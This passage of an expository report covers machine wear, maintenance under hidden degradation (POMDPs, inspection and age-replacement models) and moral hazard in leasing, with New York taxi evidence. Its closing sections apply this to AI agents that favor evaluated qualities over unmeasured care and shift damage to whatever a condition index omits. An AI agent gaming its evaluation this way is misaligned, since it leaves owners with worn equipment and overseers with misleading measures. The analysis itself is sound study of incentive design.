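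Kumar and colleagues believe that most utilities count only 10 to 30 percent of the true cost of a start, which would put them in the expensive part of the curve. They may be right, but the "true" cost is Intertek APTECH's own estimate, and the company sells such estimates to utilities.

Kumar's 2020 update for the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which oversees the reliability of the western grid, projects costs for 2030. It softens an earlier warning about changing output faster than usual, which in 2012 appeared to multiply wear on coal units by 1.5 to 10. The update finds no measurable extra cost from changing output 25 percent faster, although doubling the speed still raises costs at steam plants. Among the newer plant types it adds, gas plants designed for fast starts are much cheaper to cycle than other combined-cycle plants, while the most efficient new combined-cycle plants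 cost slightly more to cycle than older ones.

The update also projects that hot and warm starts at many older steam plants will cost slightly less in 2030 than the 2012 report estimated, partly because owners are spending less on maintenance. The damage then causes breakdowns. In the 2012 report, each extra hot start added 0.0086 percentage points to a small coal unit's forced outage rate, a measure of how much production it loses to breakdowns. The 2020 projection is 0.0194, more than twice as high. A designer who set the wear charge from maintenance bills alone would therefore lower the charge for a start while each start became more likely to lead to a breakdown.

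## What can be done when the degradation cannot be observed?

Until now, the pump's owner has known each week whether the pump was good or worn, even though output alone doesn't show this. Real owners may know less. Some can learn a machine's condition only by stopping and inspecting it. Some rely on sensor readings, such as vibration, that are only loosely related to the condition. Some learn nothing about the condition until the machine fails. Others can measure the condition but don't know how fast their particular machine wears.

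### A pump that shows nothing until it fails

Suppose the owner can see only whether the pump is working. An overhaul still costs 50 and leaves a good pump, whatever its condition was before. The owner can time overhauls only by the number of weeks since the last overhaul or replacement, so this becomes an age-replacement problem.

After *k* weeks of gentle running, the pump is still working if it has moved down by no more than one step. The probability of this is

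*S*(*k*) = 0.95^*k* + *k* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*k* − 1).

If the owner plans an overhaul after *T* weeks, each cycle costs 50, or 200 if the pump fails first. Earnings per week are therefore

10 − [50 + 150(1 − *S*(*T*))] / [*S*(0) + *S*(1) + … + *S*(*T* − 1)].

| Planned overhaul | Chance of failing first | Average cycle, weeks | Earnings per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 weeks | 9% | 9.7 | 3.55 |
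| After 20 weeks | 26% | 18.1 | 5.05 |
| After 33 weeks | 50% | 26.2 | 5.26 |
| After 50 weeks | 72% | 32.9 | 5.19 |
| Never | 100% | 40 | 5.00 |

The best interval between overhauls is about 33 weeks, but the exact choice matters little. No schedule does well, because half the pumps fail before their 33-week overhaul, and more than a third of those that reach it are still good. Running the pump hard or leaving it idle for part of the cycle doesn't help either.

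The owner earned 7.5 a week when the pump's condition was visible. The value of information is the difference between the best earnings with it and the best earnings without it. For the pump, this is 7.5 − 5.26 = 2.24 a week, the most the owner should pay for a perfect gauge. The best possible schedule adds only 0.26 a week to the earnings from running the pump until it fails.

Like quasi-option value, the value of information is never negative, and it is zero if the information wouldn't change what the owner does. If an overhaul cost more than 100, the owner would let worn pumps fail anyway, so even a perfect gauge would be useless.

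Hiding the pump's condition also raises the wear charge. Under the best plan, a week's output minus its charge equals the long-run average, so a gentle week now carries a charge of 10 − 5.26 = 4.74, compared with 2.5 when the owner could see the condition. For a new pump, the charge for a hard week rises from 10 to about 19. The charges rise because the owner can't respond to wear in time, not because the pump wears faster.

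### Paying for an inspection

Suppose the owner can buy an inspection that reveals the pump's true condition. If the pump is worn, the owner overhauls it. If it is good, the owner starts counting weeks again from zero, because a good pump has the same prospects as a new one. The best interval depends on the price of an inspection:

| Cost of an inspection | Best interval | Earnings per week |
|---|---|---|
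| 0 | Every week | 7.50 |
| 1 | Every 3 weeks | 6.93 |
| 5 | Every 8 weeks | 6.17 |
| 10 | Every 13 weeks | 5.72 |
| 20 or more | Never | 5.26 |

At a cost of 20 or more, the owner does better to overhaul the pump every 33 weeks without looking.

The delay-time model, which A. H. Christer introduced in the 1970s, describes inspections for hidden defects. In the model, a defect first becomes detectable and then, after a period called the delay time, causes a breakdown. An inspection during the delay time lets the owner repair the defect before the breakdown. For the pump, the delay time is the period it spends worn, which averages 20 weeks under gentle running.

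Suppose defects are equally likely to start at any moment, inspections take place every *T* weeks, and every inspection finds any defect present. A defect causes a breakdown if its delay time is shorter than the time left until the next inspection. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that a delay time is no longer than *x*, the share of defects that cause breakdowns is

(1/*T*) ∫₀^*T* *F*(*x*) d*x*.

If the delay between a defect appearing and the failure is always exactly 4 weeks, inspections every 4 weeks catch every defect, while inspections every 8 weeks catch only half. In the pump example, with inspections every 8 weeks, about 17 percent of worn pumps fail before anyone inspects them.

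The delay time is hard to measure because maintenance records show when somebody found a defect but not when it began. Christer asked maintenance staff how long ago they could first have noticed each defect, and how much longer its repair could have waited. The model therefore depends on their judgment as well as on records.

### Turning signals into a belief

Many machines give some sign of their condition without an inspection. Suppose the pump has a warning light that comes on at the end of a week with probability 0.8 if the pump is worn and 0.2 if it is good. The signal from the hidden gear in Zhang and colleagues' bearing-and-gear example is equally accurate.

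An owner who overhauls the pump whenever the light comes on loses about 1.95 a week, which is far worse than having no light. The light comes on one week in five even when the pump is good, so most of the overhauls are wasted. The owner has to combine each signal with the evidence from earlier weeks.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the decision-maker sees only signals of the state. The decision-maker keeps a belief state, a list of probabilities for the possible states, and uses it to choose actions. For a working pump, the belief state is a single number *b*, the probability that the pump is worn.

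Suppose *b* is 0.20 and the owner runs the pump gently for a week. The owner updates the belief in three steps:

1. Allow for wear. The pump is now good with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, worn with probability 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.23, and failed with probability 0.01.
2. Compare the explanations for what happened. The probability that the pump is worn and the light is on is 0.23 × 0.8 = 0.184. The probability that it is good and the light is on is 0.76 × 0.2 = 0.152.
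3. Divide. If the light is on, *b* becomes 0.184/(0.184 + 0.152), or about 0.55. If the pump is working and the light is off, the same calculation gives about 0.07.

A second warning the following week would raise *b* to about 0.83. In general, let *P*(*s*, *s′*) be the probability that the chosen action moves the machine from condition *s* to *s′*, and let *B*(*s′*, *z*) be the probability of signal *z* in condition *s′*. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief as

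*b′*(*s′*) = *B*(*s′*, *z*) Σₛ *b*(*s*) *P*(*s*, *s′*) / (overall probability of *z*).

The belief state contains everything in the history of signals that matters for the future, so the owner doesn't need to remember anything else.

### Run, inspect or overhaul?

The belief takes the place of the condition in the equation for relative value. Let *g* be the long-run earnings per week, *i* the cost of an inspection and *h*(*b*) the relative value of a pump with belief *b*. Leaving out hard running and idling, *h*(*b*) is the largest of three values:

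| Action | Value |
|---|---|
| Run gently | 10 − *g* + (1 − 0.05*b*) E[*h*(*b′*)] + 0.05*b*(*h*(0) − 200) |
| Inspect | (1 − *b*) *h*(0) + *b* *h*(1) − *i* |
| Overhaul | *h*(0) − 50 |

If the owner runs the pump, it survives the week with probability 1 − 0.05*b* and gives a new signal. Otherwise it fails, and the owner buys a new one. An inspection shows whether the pump is worn, so *b* becomes 0 or 1. Since the owner will overhaul a pump that turns out to be worn, *h*(1) equals *h*(0) − 50. Inspecting is therefore better than overhauling without inspecting when *i* is less than 50(1 − *b*). If an inspection costs 5, inspecting is better whenever *b* is below 0.9.

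The best plan is often a threshold policy, in which the owner acts once the belief *b* passes a certain level. For the pump with no gauge, one more week of gentle running earns 10, which is 4.74 more than the long-run average of 5.26. It also has a 0.05*b* chance of adding 150 to the bill, an expected cost of 7.5*b*. The owner should therefore overhaul the pump once *b* passes 4.74/7.5, or about 0.63. After *k* gentle weeks without a failure, *b* is *k*/(*k* + 19), which passes 0.63 in week 33, so overhauling at the belief threshold is the same rule as overhauling at the best age.

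With the warning light, the owner can approximate a belief threshold by counting warnings. Overhauling after two consecutive warnings earns 5.73 a week, after three 6.58, and after four 6.47. The light is therefore worth at least 6.58 − 5.26 = 1.32 a week, more than half the value of a perfect gauge, provided the operator doesn't tamper with it.

Zhang and colleagues model a machine whose owner can fully observe the bearing's condition but must infer the gear's from signals. They prove that threshold policies are best under certain conditions, mainly that a machine in worse shape is more likely to decline further and to give worse signals. As the bearing wears, the owner should replace both parts at a lower level of belief that the gear has deteriorated. More accurate signals raise the thresholds, because the owner can wait for better evidence.

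In 64 test cases, Zhang and colleagues compared their best policy with two simpler ones. Using a single fixed threshold for the gear, while still optimizing the bearing's replacement, cost 1.87 percent more on average. Using fixed thresholds for both parts cost 3.29 percent more. Both simpler policies still require updating the belief about the gear every period, but an owner who does so can use simple rules at little extra cost.

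### Why exact solutions are hard

Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik showed in 1973 how to solve a POMDP exactly over a fixed number of periods. Their example is a machine that has two internal components and makes one item an hour. Each component has a 0.1 chance of failing in an hour, and a failed component spoils half the items it works on. The owner can make an item, make one and examine it, stop to inspect the components and replace any that have failed, or replace both without looking. A good item is worth 1, and examining it costs 0.25. An inspection costs 0.5 plus 1 for each failed component, and replacing both without looking costs 2.

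The probability that both new components still work after an hour is 0.81. A spoiled item means at least one has failed, while a good item raises that probability to about 0.90. The owner has to decide whether this evidence is worth 0.25.

Smallwood and Sondik's method relies on the fact that a plan's expected earnings are a straight line in *b*, the probability that the machine is worn. For example, a plan that would earn 100 from a good machine and 40 from a worn one earns 100 − 60*b* on average. The best plan at each belief is the one whose line is highest there, so the owner has to compare only a finite number of lines instead of working out the best plan separately for every possible belief.

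However, the number of plans grows very quickly. With four actions and two signals, there are 4 plans for one period, 64 for two and 16,384 for three. The method can discard any plan that is never the best, but large problems still need approximations.

### Choosing the load from sensor data

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a POMDP to choose both how hard to run a machine and when to replace the worn part. The method estimates a bearing's hidden condition from 11 features of its vibration. Each period, the controller either picks one of three speeds, which earn 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, or makes a planned replacement at a cost of 6. A failure costs 25.

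In simulation, this policy earned an average of 14,617 over 50,000 periods. Staying at the slowest speed earned 11,127, the middle speed earned 5,846, and the fastest lost 9,213. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of changing speed from the benefit of replacing the bearing in time.

The policy runs the bearing slowly while it is probably healthy and faster once it is probably worn, then replaces it shortly before it is likely to fail. It speeds up worn bearings because of a surprising estimate in the fitted model: a bearing in the last stage before failure has an 89 percent chance of failing each period at the slowest speed but only 28 percent at the fastest. The slowest speed also had the heaviest load in the experiment, which may explain part of the difference. But the paper lists only one bearing life for each speed, so the estimates could easily be wrong, and an agent that trusted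 them would run nearly broken bearings at full speed.

### When each machine wears at its own rate

Measuring a machine's condition isn't enough if the owner doesn't know how fast it wears. Suppose the owner can see the pump's condition, but its chance of deteriorating in a gentle week is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.10. If the pump stays in good condition for 20 such weeks, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises only to about 75 percent.

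*Risk or Replace* (Moradi, Drent and colleagues, 2026) studies parts that suffer random damage and fail when their total damage passes a known level. The owner can measure the damage, but each part accumulates it at its own hidden rate. A POMDP can handle this by including the belief about the rate in the state. In the paper's main example, the state then has to include the damage so far, the number of shocks and the part's age. With 30 levels of damage and up to 60 shocks and 60 periods, the state has about 100,000 possible values.

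Their alternative separates learning from deciding:

1. For each possible rate of wear, work out how close to the failure level an owner who knew the rate would let the part get. This distance is the safety margin.
2. Estimate the rate of the part in use from its own measurements, starting from what is known about similar parts.
3. Replace the part when its damage enters the safety margin for the estimated rate.

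If running costs don't rise with damage, the rule for setting the margin is almost the same as the one for age replacement, except that it uses the chance that the next period's damage will cause a failure instead of the failure rate. If a failure costs an extra 4 and the long-run cost is 0.1 a period, the owner accepts up to a 2.5 percent chance of failure in the next period. A part that wears faster needs a wider margin to stay within that limit.

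Moradi and colleagues tested the method on measurements from 52 filaments for hospital X-ray tubes. It cost 0.63 percent less on average than a policy calculated from a POMDP, but 0.35 percent more when only five filaments were available to estimate how rates vary. The POMDP policy is best only if its model of the filaments is exactly right, so a simpler method can beat it on real data. The differences are small enough to call the result a tie, but the new method is much faster to compute.

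In simulations, the new method cost an average of 6.59 percent more than a planner who knew every part's true rate when damage came in whole units, and 3.3 percent more when damage could take any value. The POMDP policy, which could be calculated only for whole units, cost 7.11 percent more than the same planner. Not knowing the rate matters less for long-lived parts. With whole units of damage, tripling the failure level reduced the new method's extra cost from 11.05 to 3.06 percent, because the owner had more time to learn the rate.

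### Where the odds come from

All these methods need a model of how machines deteriorate, and the model usually comes from machines that have already failed. Zhang and colleagues explain that one failure isn't enough because a machine that only gets worse goes from good to worn at most once, so a single life gives at most one example of each step. They estimated their model from 200 simulated histories, and the expected cost calculated from it was within 2.75 percent of the true figure. Xu and colleagues use run-to-failure records from bearings and, in a second test, from 100 simulated aircraft engines. Moradi and colleagues use other filaments to estimate how much wear rates vary.

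An owner with one machine and no similar machines to learn from can't do this. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, studies an agent that must spend its whole working life in one body whose resistance to wear it doesn't know. (Nociception is the sensing of actual or threatened damage to the body.) In the model, the body's integrity falls each period by

*d*/*κ*,

where *d* is the wear that the work would cause in a standard body and *κ* is this body's resistance. If two bodies do the same work, the difference in their integrity is approximately

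(1/*κ*₂ − 1/*κ*₁) × (total *d* so far).

Until the body has done some work that causes wear, there is no difference between a strong body and a weak one for any measurement to detect. More work produces both more evidence and more damage, so the agent can learn how fast its body wears only by using up some of the capacity it wanted to protect.

Suppose a machine starts with 100 points of integrity and loses either 1 or 2 points a week. Its gauge has a typical error of 5 points. To tell the two rates apart from one reading, with a 5 percent chance of being wrong either way, the owner must wait until they would produce integrity levels about 16.5 points apart. This takes about 17 weeks, by which time a machine losing 2 points a week has lost about a third of its integrity.

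Better measurement would give the answer sooner, so the barrier isn't absolute. In Maass's simulated knees, the signals available to the agent explain at most 4 percent of the variation in resistance to wear. Without the assumed noise and differences in sensitivity, the same signals would explain 63 to 75 percent. Maass accepts that a finer signal would let the agent estimate the rate again. Many machines have better sensors than a knee, so the problem is most serious where measurement is poor, damage is permanent and no similar machines exist.

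### Acting on felt wear

Maass's agent has a signal somewhat like pain instead of an estimate of its rate of wear. The signal rises with the load an activity puts on the body and with the damage already there, so the same job produces a stronger signal as the body wears out. Because the signal is present only while the agent does the harmful work, the agent can tell which activity to avoid.

The agent remembers how much each activity earned and how much it hurt. Each period, it chooses the mix of work with the highest expected earnings, subject to a ceiling on total felt load. The ceiling for the knees is 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Maass calculates it from the felt load of a fresh knee doing its usual work and the ratio between the stress at which cartilage begins to fail and its normal peak stress. The agent doesn't know its own resistance to wear, but the ceiling depends on research into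 other knees.

Memory matters because the agent assumes that work it hasn't tried doesn't hurt. When the ceiling forces it to give up a painful job, it moves to the untried job with the highest reward, which may be almost as harmful. If it remembers the pain, it rules out harmful jobs one by one until it reaches less harmful work. If it forgets, it returns to the old job as soon as the pain fades.

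Maass tested this on 2,000 simulated floor layers, whose knees wear at rates based on published studies. They start work at 16 and can work until 65, choosing among eight types of working day. A career ends early when the knee can no longer support half of a healthy worker's output.

| How the simulated worker behaves | Age when the career ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort, without the signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
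| Feels the signal but remembers only the latest period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels the signal and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

With the signal and memory, 69.3 percent of the workers gained working years and none lost any. Output rose for 76.9 percent but fell for 23.1 percent. Workers with the signal but only a short memory went back to heavy work an average of 6.6 times in a career.

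Workers who spared their knees from the first day had the longest careers in the table, but they needed to know in advance which work was gentlest. An owner with data from similar machines often has this knowledge. Maass also trained agents on many simulated bodies so they could learn a good general schedule. For these agents, the signal added only 0.65 years and reduced output by 0.54. The signal is therefore worth much more to an agent that knows nothing about similar bodies than to one trained on them.

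### When a wear signal helps

According to Maass, the signal can be useful only when the agent can't predict the danger to its own body, avoiding the danger requires little sacrifice, and ignoring it causes large losses. Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee a benefit. Maass also says that the floor layer, as an individual, doesn't meet the third condition, so the results for knees don't test the conditions.

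A simulated fleet of machines tests them more directly. Each machine can do eight kinds of work that pay about the same, but it has a hidden vulnerability to one of them. Each incident makes another more likely, and the third destroys the machine. When trained agents always took their preferred action, they lost 15 percent of their machines with both the signal and memory, 55 percent without the signal, and 53 percent without memory. With the usual randomness in their choices, the median loss with both was 38 percent, which missed the target Maass had set beforehand.

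A simulated rover does not meet the first condition, because its wear follows predictably from its load. Simple caution produced 181 of the 196 extra months of service, and the signal added only 15. The signal extended a simulated care robot's service from 51 months to 323, but the robot did better without the memory. It could calculate the wear from every activity using readings from its motors, so it did not need to remember old activities, and remembering them shortened its service by 34 months.

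All this evidence comes from simulations, and Maass assumed, rather than measured, how much bodies differ in their resistance to wear. The size of the benefit also depends on workplace rules. When Maass added a rule limiting how much every floor layer could kneel, the signal and memory shortened careers by about a year on average, and 43.6 percent of workers lost working years. A general limit on load had already provided most of the protection.

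The pump's owner can use a similar limit without knowing the exact rate of wear. Suppose the pump's condition is visible and the owner overhauls it promptly, but the chances of wear could be half or double the figures assumed so far. If they are double, gentle running earns 5 a week and hard running loses 6. If they are half, gentle running earns 8.75 and hard running earns 9. A ban on hard running therefore saves the owner 11 a week if the chances are double, and costs 0.25 a week if they are half.

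## What if the operator gains by hiding the wear?

The methods so far assume that whoever plans the pump's use also owns it and wants to know its true condition. An owner who ignores a warning light pays for the failure, but an operator who earns money from output and never pays for repairs may prefer the light to stay off, because the owner might respond to a warning by slowing the pump down.

Unseen damage is damage that nobody has detected, and better sensors can reveal it. A hidden action is an operator's choice that the owner cannot observe directly, such as running a pump too hard, and the operator may gain by keeping quiet about it. Either can occur without the other. A taxi owner may find worn brakes every month without learning how the driver brakes, and an honest operator may not know that a pump is worn.

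Suppose the pump's owner leases it out for a fixed weekly fee. The operator keeps the output, which the owner never sees, and the owner pays for overhauls. Running the pump hard earns the operator 4 more a week and costs the owner 7.5 more in expected wear. The owner can't be sure from a worn pump that the operator ran it hard, because gentle running also causes wear. If half of all operators run their pumps hard, one in five of the pumps that become worn in a given week was run gently. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard.

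### Paying for output when nobody measures care

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study people who have several tasks, such as workers who must both produce goods and look after their machines. In the model, an operator chooses how much effort, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, to put into each of *n* tasks. The effort has a personal cost *C*(*t*) and brings the owner an expected benefit *B*(*t*). The owner sees only the measures

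*x* = *μ*(*t*) + *ε*,

where *μ*(*t*) is the average result of the effort and *ε* is random noise with a normal distribution. Pay is *α*ᵀ*x* + *β*, where *β* is a fixed wage and *α* lists the rate of pay for each measure.

The operator dislikes risk, to a degree *r*. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that the operator would value as much as the uncertain pay, after subtracting the cost of effort:

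CE = *α*ᵀ*μ*(*t*) + *β* − *C*(*t*) − ½*r* *α*ᵀΣ*α*.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The last term is the cost of bearing risk, which rises with the square of the pay rate. If *r* is 0.5 and a single measure has a variance of 4, the risk costs the operator 1 at a pay rate of 1, and 4 at a pay rate of 2. The owner has to compensate the operator for this cost, so the best pay rates maximize *B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r* *α*ᵀΣ*α*, given the effort the operator will choose in response. The fixed wage only determines how the owner and operator split the gains.

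Now suppose there are two tasks, output (*t*₁) and care (*t*₂), and the owner can measure only output, with a noise variance of σ². Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the owner's gain from one more unit of each kind of effort, and let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be the operator's cost. The operator puts effort into output until *C*₁ equals the pay rate *α*, and into care until *C*₂ equals zero. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without extra pay.)

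If the owner raises *α*, the operator works harder on output. This usually makes care more tiring, so the operator cuts back on care until *C*₂ is zero again. Write *C*₁₂ for the amount by which a unit of effort on one task raises the cost of the next unit on the other, and *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ for its effect on the same task. Each extra unit of output effort then displaces *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units of care. The best rate of pay is

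*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

The numerator is the value of an extra unit of output effort minus the value of the care lost. The denominator lowers pay further when output is hard to measure or the operator dislikes risk.

Suppose a unit of output effort is worth 10 to the owner, a unit of care is worth 12, and each extra unit of output effort displaces half a unit of care. Even if the owner can measure output perfectly, the best rate of pay for output is 10 − 6 = 4. If care is worth 20 or more, the owner should pay nothing extra for output. But if the two tasks help each other, perhaps because a clean pump is easier to run, *C*₁₂ is negative and paying for output also increases care.

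Care can disappear if the operator minds only the total hours worked. Suppose an operator is happy to work 40 hours a week. On a fixed wage, the operator doesn't mind how those hours are divided and will spend 10 on care if the owner asks. If the owner pays even a cent extra for output, the operator spends all 40 on output. When the job is worthless without some care, a fixed wage is therefore best, even for an operator who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers can check quality more easily, often do.

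### Who keeps the machine's value?

Holmstrom and Milgrom then apply the model to an asset whose change in value nobody can measure. They point out that accountants usually write assets down on a fixed schedule, so the accounts don't show how well an operator treated a machine. If the owner keeps the machine's value and both output and care matter greatly, the best contract pays the operator a fixed wage. If the operator keeps the machine's value, the best contract pays for output. Without that pay, the operator would use the machine too cautiously or spend too much time looking after it.

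Transferring ownership to the operator therefore solves the problem without anyone having to measure care. An operator who bought the pump, kept its output and paid for its overhauls would earn 7.5 a week by running it gently and 4 by running it hard. But ownership also exposes the operator to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the original owner should keep the machine if the operator strongly dislikes risk, if the machine's value varies a lot by chance, or if output is hard to measure. They cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit.

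Another remedy is to make different people responsible for output and care. The owner can then tie the producer's pay strongly to output without drawing effort away from care. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that some tasks can't be separated. A mechanic can take over greasing the pump, but whoever sets its speed also controls how fast it wears.

The owner can also restrict what the operator may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze employees who do personal business during working hours, and find that employers should allow less of it when they can't measure and reward the main job well. An employer may be right to ban an activity that is more valuable than one it permits, if employees would spend too much time on it. A device that prevents the pump from being run hard would protect the owner even if the owner can't measure the operator's care.

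### Evidence from New York taxis

Some of New York's yellow taxi drivers own their cars and others lease them, so the two groups can be compared. Jackson and Schneider (2010), in *Do Social Connections Reduce Moral Hazard?*, explain that drivers who lease pay a flat fee, buy their own fuel, and keep all the fares. The taxi's owner pays for maintenance and repairs ($4,000 to $10,000 a year), most of the insurance, and a new car when the old one wears out (about $28,000). Aggressive driving brings in more fares, and the owner can't monitor it at a reasonable cost.

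Schneider (2010), in *Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts*, compared all the city's long-term lessees with its owner-drivers. The blog post *SSRN-Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts* (2009) quotes these results from a 2008 draft, so the final figures may differ:

| Outcome | How much higher the lessees' rate was in 2005 | Share of lessees' cases due to moral hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, per mile | 62% | 18% |
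| Driving violations, per mile | 64% | 34% |
| Failed vehicle inspections | 67% | 30% |

The gaps alone don't prove that leasing makes people careless, because safer drivers may be more likely to buy a taxi. Schneider addressed this in three ways, which gave similar results. He adjusted for the drivers' known characteristics. He also used the rate of taxi ownership in a driver's community as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether people lease but shouldn't otherwise affect how they drive. And he compared 1,130 drivers before and after they switched from leasing to owning.

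Each method has a weakness. Communities that encourage ownership may also encourage careful driving, and people may buy a taxi just as their lives become more settled. But these biases are less likely to all produce similar answers. If the two columns of the table are comparable, moral hazard explains almost nine-tenths of the gap in violations, three-quarters of the gap in failed inspections, and just under half of the gap in accidents. Of the three, failed inspections come closest to measuring wear, though inspectors don't see how the car was driven.

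Jackson and Schneider asked whether social ties make lessees more careful, comparing drivers who leased a taxi from an owner born in the same country as them with drivers whose owner was born elsewhere. Their main measure was the number of summonses for breaking taxi rules during a lease of about six months. Drivers with an owner from the same country received 0.09 fewer summonses, a moderate difference given a standard deviation of 0.72.

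The difference was larger in three comparisons meant to remove the effect of who leases from whom. The first compared countries, and going from none of the leasing being between compatriots to all of it went with 0.35 fewer summonses per driver. The second looked at drivers who switched between owners from their own country and other owners, though there were only 58 of them. The third used whether a driver happened to live on the same census block as an owner from the same country.

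The benefit grew with the number of the owner's compatriots living near the owner, but not with the number living near the driver. Jackson and Schneider conclude that drivers probably feared punishment by the owner's community. They had no data on repair costs, but the clearest reductions were in summonses that also bring the owner a fine, such as those for a car in poor condition. This fits the idea that drivers were sparing the owner expense.

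People also take less care when an insurer pays for more of the damage. *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts* (Weisburd, 2015) studied Israeli drivers whose employers provided their insurance. Each $100 cut in what an accident cost the driver raised the chance of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, when the average chance was 16.3 percent.

A higher resale price doesn't necessarily mean that a car was treated better. *Leasing, Lemons, and Moral Hazard* reports that formerly leased cars fetch higher prices on the used market than cars whose first drivers bought them. But buyers tend to keep good cars and sell bad ones, while lessees often return both, so leased cars can be better on average even if their drivers treated them worse.

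### Contracts for the care of someone else's machine

An owner who can't see how an operator uses a machine may still be able to inspect it afterwards. Suppose the operator leases the pump and must pay 50 if a good pump comes back worn after a week. Before the lease fee, the operator can then expect to earn 7.5 by running it gently and 4 by running it hard. The charge makes gentle use more profitable, and the owner doesn't need proof of how the operator ran the pump.

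However, the operator must be able to pay. If the operator can lose no more than a deposit of 20, running the pump hard earns 10 and running it gently earns 9, so the operator still gains by running it hard. The same is true of any deposit below about 27. Jackson and Schneider report that New York capped long-term taxi lessees' deposits at $500, while mechanical defects cost an average of about $7,000 per taxi each year. Owners could keep the deposit after an accident that was the driver's fault, but it was too small to cover much wear.

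The Rules of the City of New York allow some weekly taxi leases to make the driver pay for damage caused by the driver's negligence. This covers larger losses, but the owner has to show that the driver was negligent, which is hard when nobody saw the driving.

Aircraft leases often use maintenance reserves. The operator pays a set amount for each hour or flight toward later overhauls, which avoids relying on the operator to pay a large bill at the end. But a reserve doesn't encourage gentle use unless the payment depends on how the operator runs the machine. For the pump, 2.5 a week covers the expected wear from gentle running. An operator who pays that but runs the pump hard leaves the fund short by 7.5 a week.

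A lease can also give the operator some of the benefits of ownership. In *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in the Leasing Market*, Weisburd, Bird and Benporath show that a low buyback price can encourage care that a contract can't require, because a driver who expects to buy the car cheaply at the end of the lease will benefit from its good condition.

*Optimal Contract for Machine Repair and Maintenance*, by Tian, Sun and Duenyas, studies an owner who can see whether a machine is working but not whether the operator is making an effort. Effort lowers the chance of a breakdown when the machine is working and speeds up repairs when it isn't. Over time, the owner rewards the operator for each repair and penalizes each breakdown, by at least enough to make the effort worthwhile. If maintenance costs the operator 3 a week and cuts the weekly chance of a breakdown from 0.20 to 0.05, the penalty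 must be at least 3/0.15 = 20.

The operator in this model can quit and never owes the owner money, so the owner penalizes breakdowns by reducing the operator's expected future pay. After several breakdowns, too little future pay may be left to reduce. If the minimum penalty for a breakdown is larger than the minimum reward for a repair, the best contract then uses a lottery that either ends the contract or restores some of the operator's future pay. Otherwise, the lottery is unnecessary.

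The machine in Tian and colleagues' model has no hidden wear, because its chance of breaking down depends on the operator's current effort, not on past neglect. A pump can have hidden wear, so its operator could neglect maintenance for months and leave before the damage caused a failure, and the next operator would take the penalty.

### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent doesn't get tired or need a wage, but its time and computing power are limited, so Wang and Huang adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model by replacing the personal cost of effort with a fixed budget. Let *w* be the weight the designer gives to a quality, *r* its weight in the evaluation, and λ the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. The agent acts as if the weight were λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers the quality and (1 − λ)*w* if it doesn't.

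Suppose the designer gives output and care a weight of 1 each, and the evaluation covers only output, also with a weight of 1. If λ is 0.5, the agent gives output a weight of 1 and care a weight of 0.5. If each quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on output and 20 percent on care, instead of half on each.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair adds one quality, 10 tools produce at least 55 qualities and 100 tools produce at least 5,050. An evaluation of five qualities per tool would cover about 91 percent of the 55 but only 10 percent of the 5,050.

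Distortion doesn't have to keep growing as coverage falls, though they conclude that it must. In their own model, an agent with no evaluation would divide its effort exactly as the designer wants, because only the designer's weights would remain. The distortion comes from rewarding some qualities and not others, which is also why Holmstrom and Milgrom sometimes recommend a fixed wage.

A fixed reward is harder to use for an AI agent. An agent that learns only from reward can't learn anything if every action earns the same. A language model that already follows instructions might run the pump gently without a special reward, but describing incentives to it may not help. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two models on 60 tasks in 240 runs and found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the models' resources raised success on the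 hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. The tasks didn't involve looking after equipment, so the results are only indirect evidence about wear.

Risk matters less for AI agents than for people. Training usually aims for the highest average reward, so a designer doesn't have to compensate an agent for a noisy charge, although noise can slow learning. A designer can also subtract any amount from an agent's reward, so a small deposit is no longer a problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main result still holds without risk aversion, because it depends on competition between measured and unmeasured tasks. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares competing tasks to the interactions among different qualities of an AI model's output.

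Ownership works for people because the owner of a pump bears the later cost of wear even if nobody measures it. It has no obvious counterpart for an AI agent. A designer could add a handover value to the agent's reward, based on the pump's condition at the end of the task, but somebody would have to measure that condition.

Separating tasks and restricting actions carry over more easily. One agent can run the pump while another decides when to overhaul it, and a speed limit works whatever the agent's goals are. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result on outside activities suggests giving an agent less freedom when its effect on the equipment is hard to measure.

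### When the charge follows an index

A condition index, such as mileage or vibration, is a measured stand-in for capacity. If the reward penalizes an agent for changes in the index, the agent will try to avoid those changes, whether or not this preserves capacity. The result about omitted attributes from the start of the report also applies here, so the damage moves to whatever the index leaves out.

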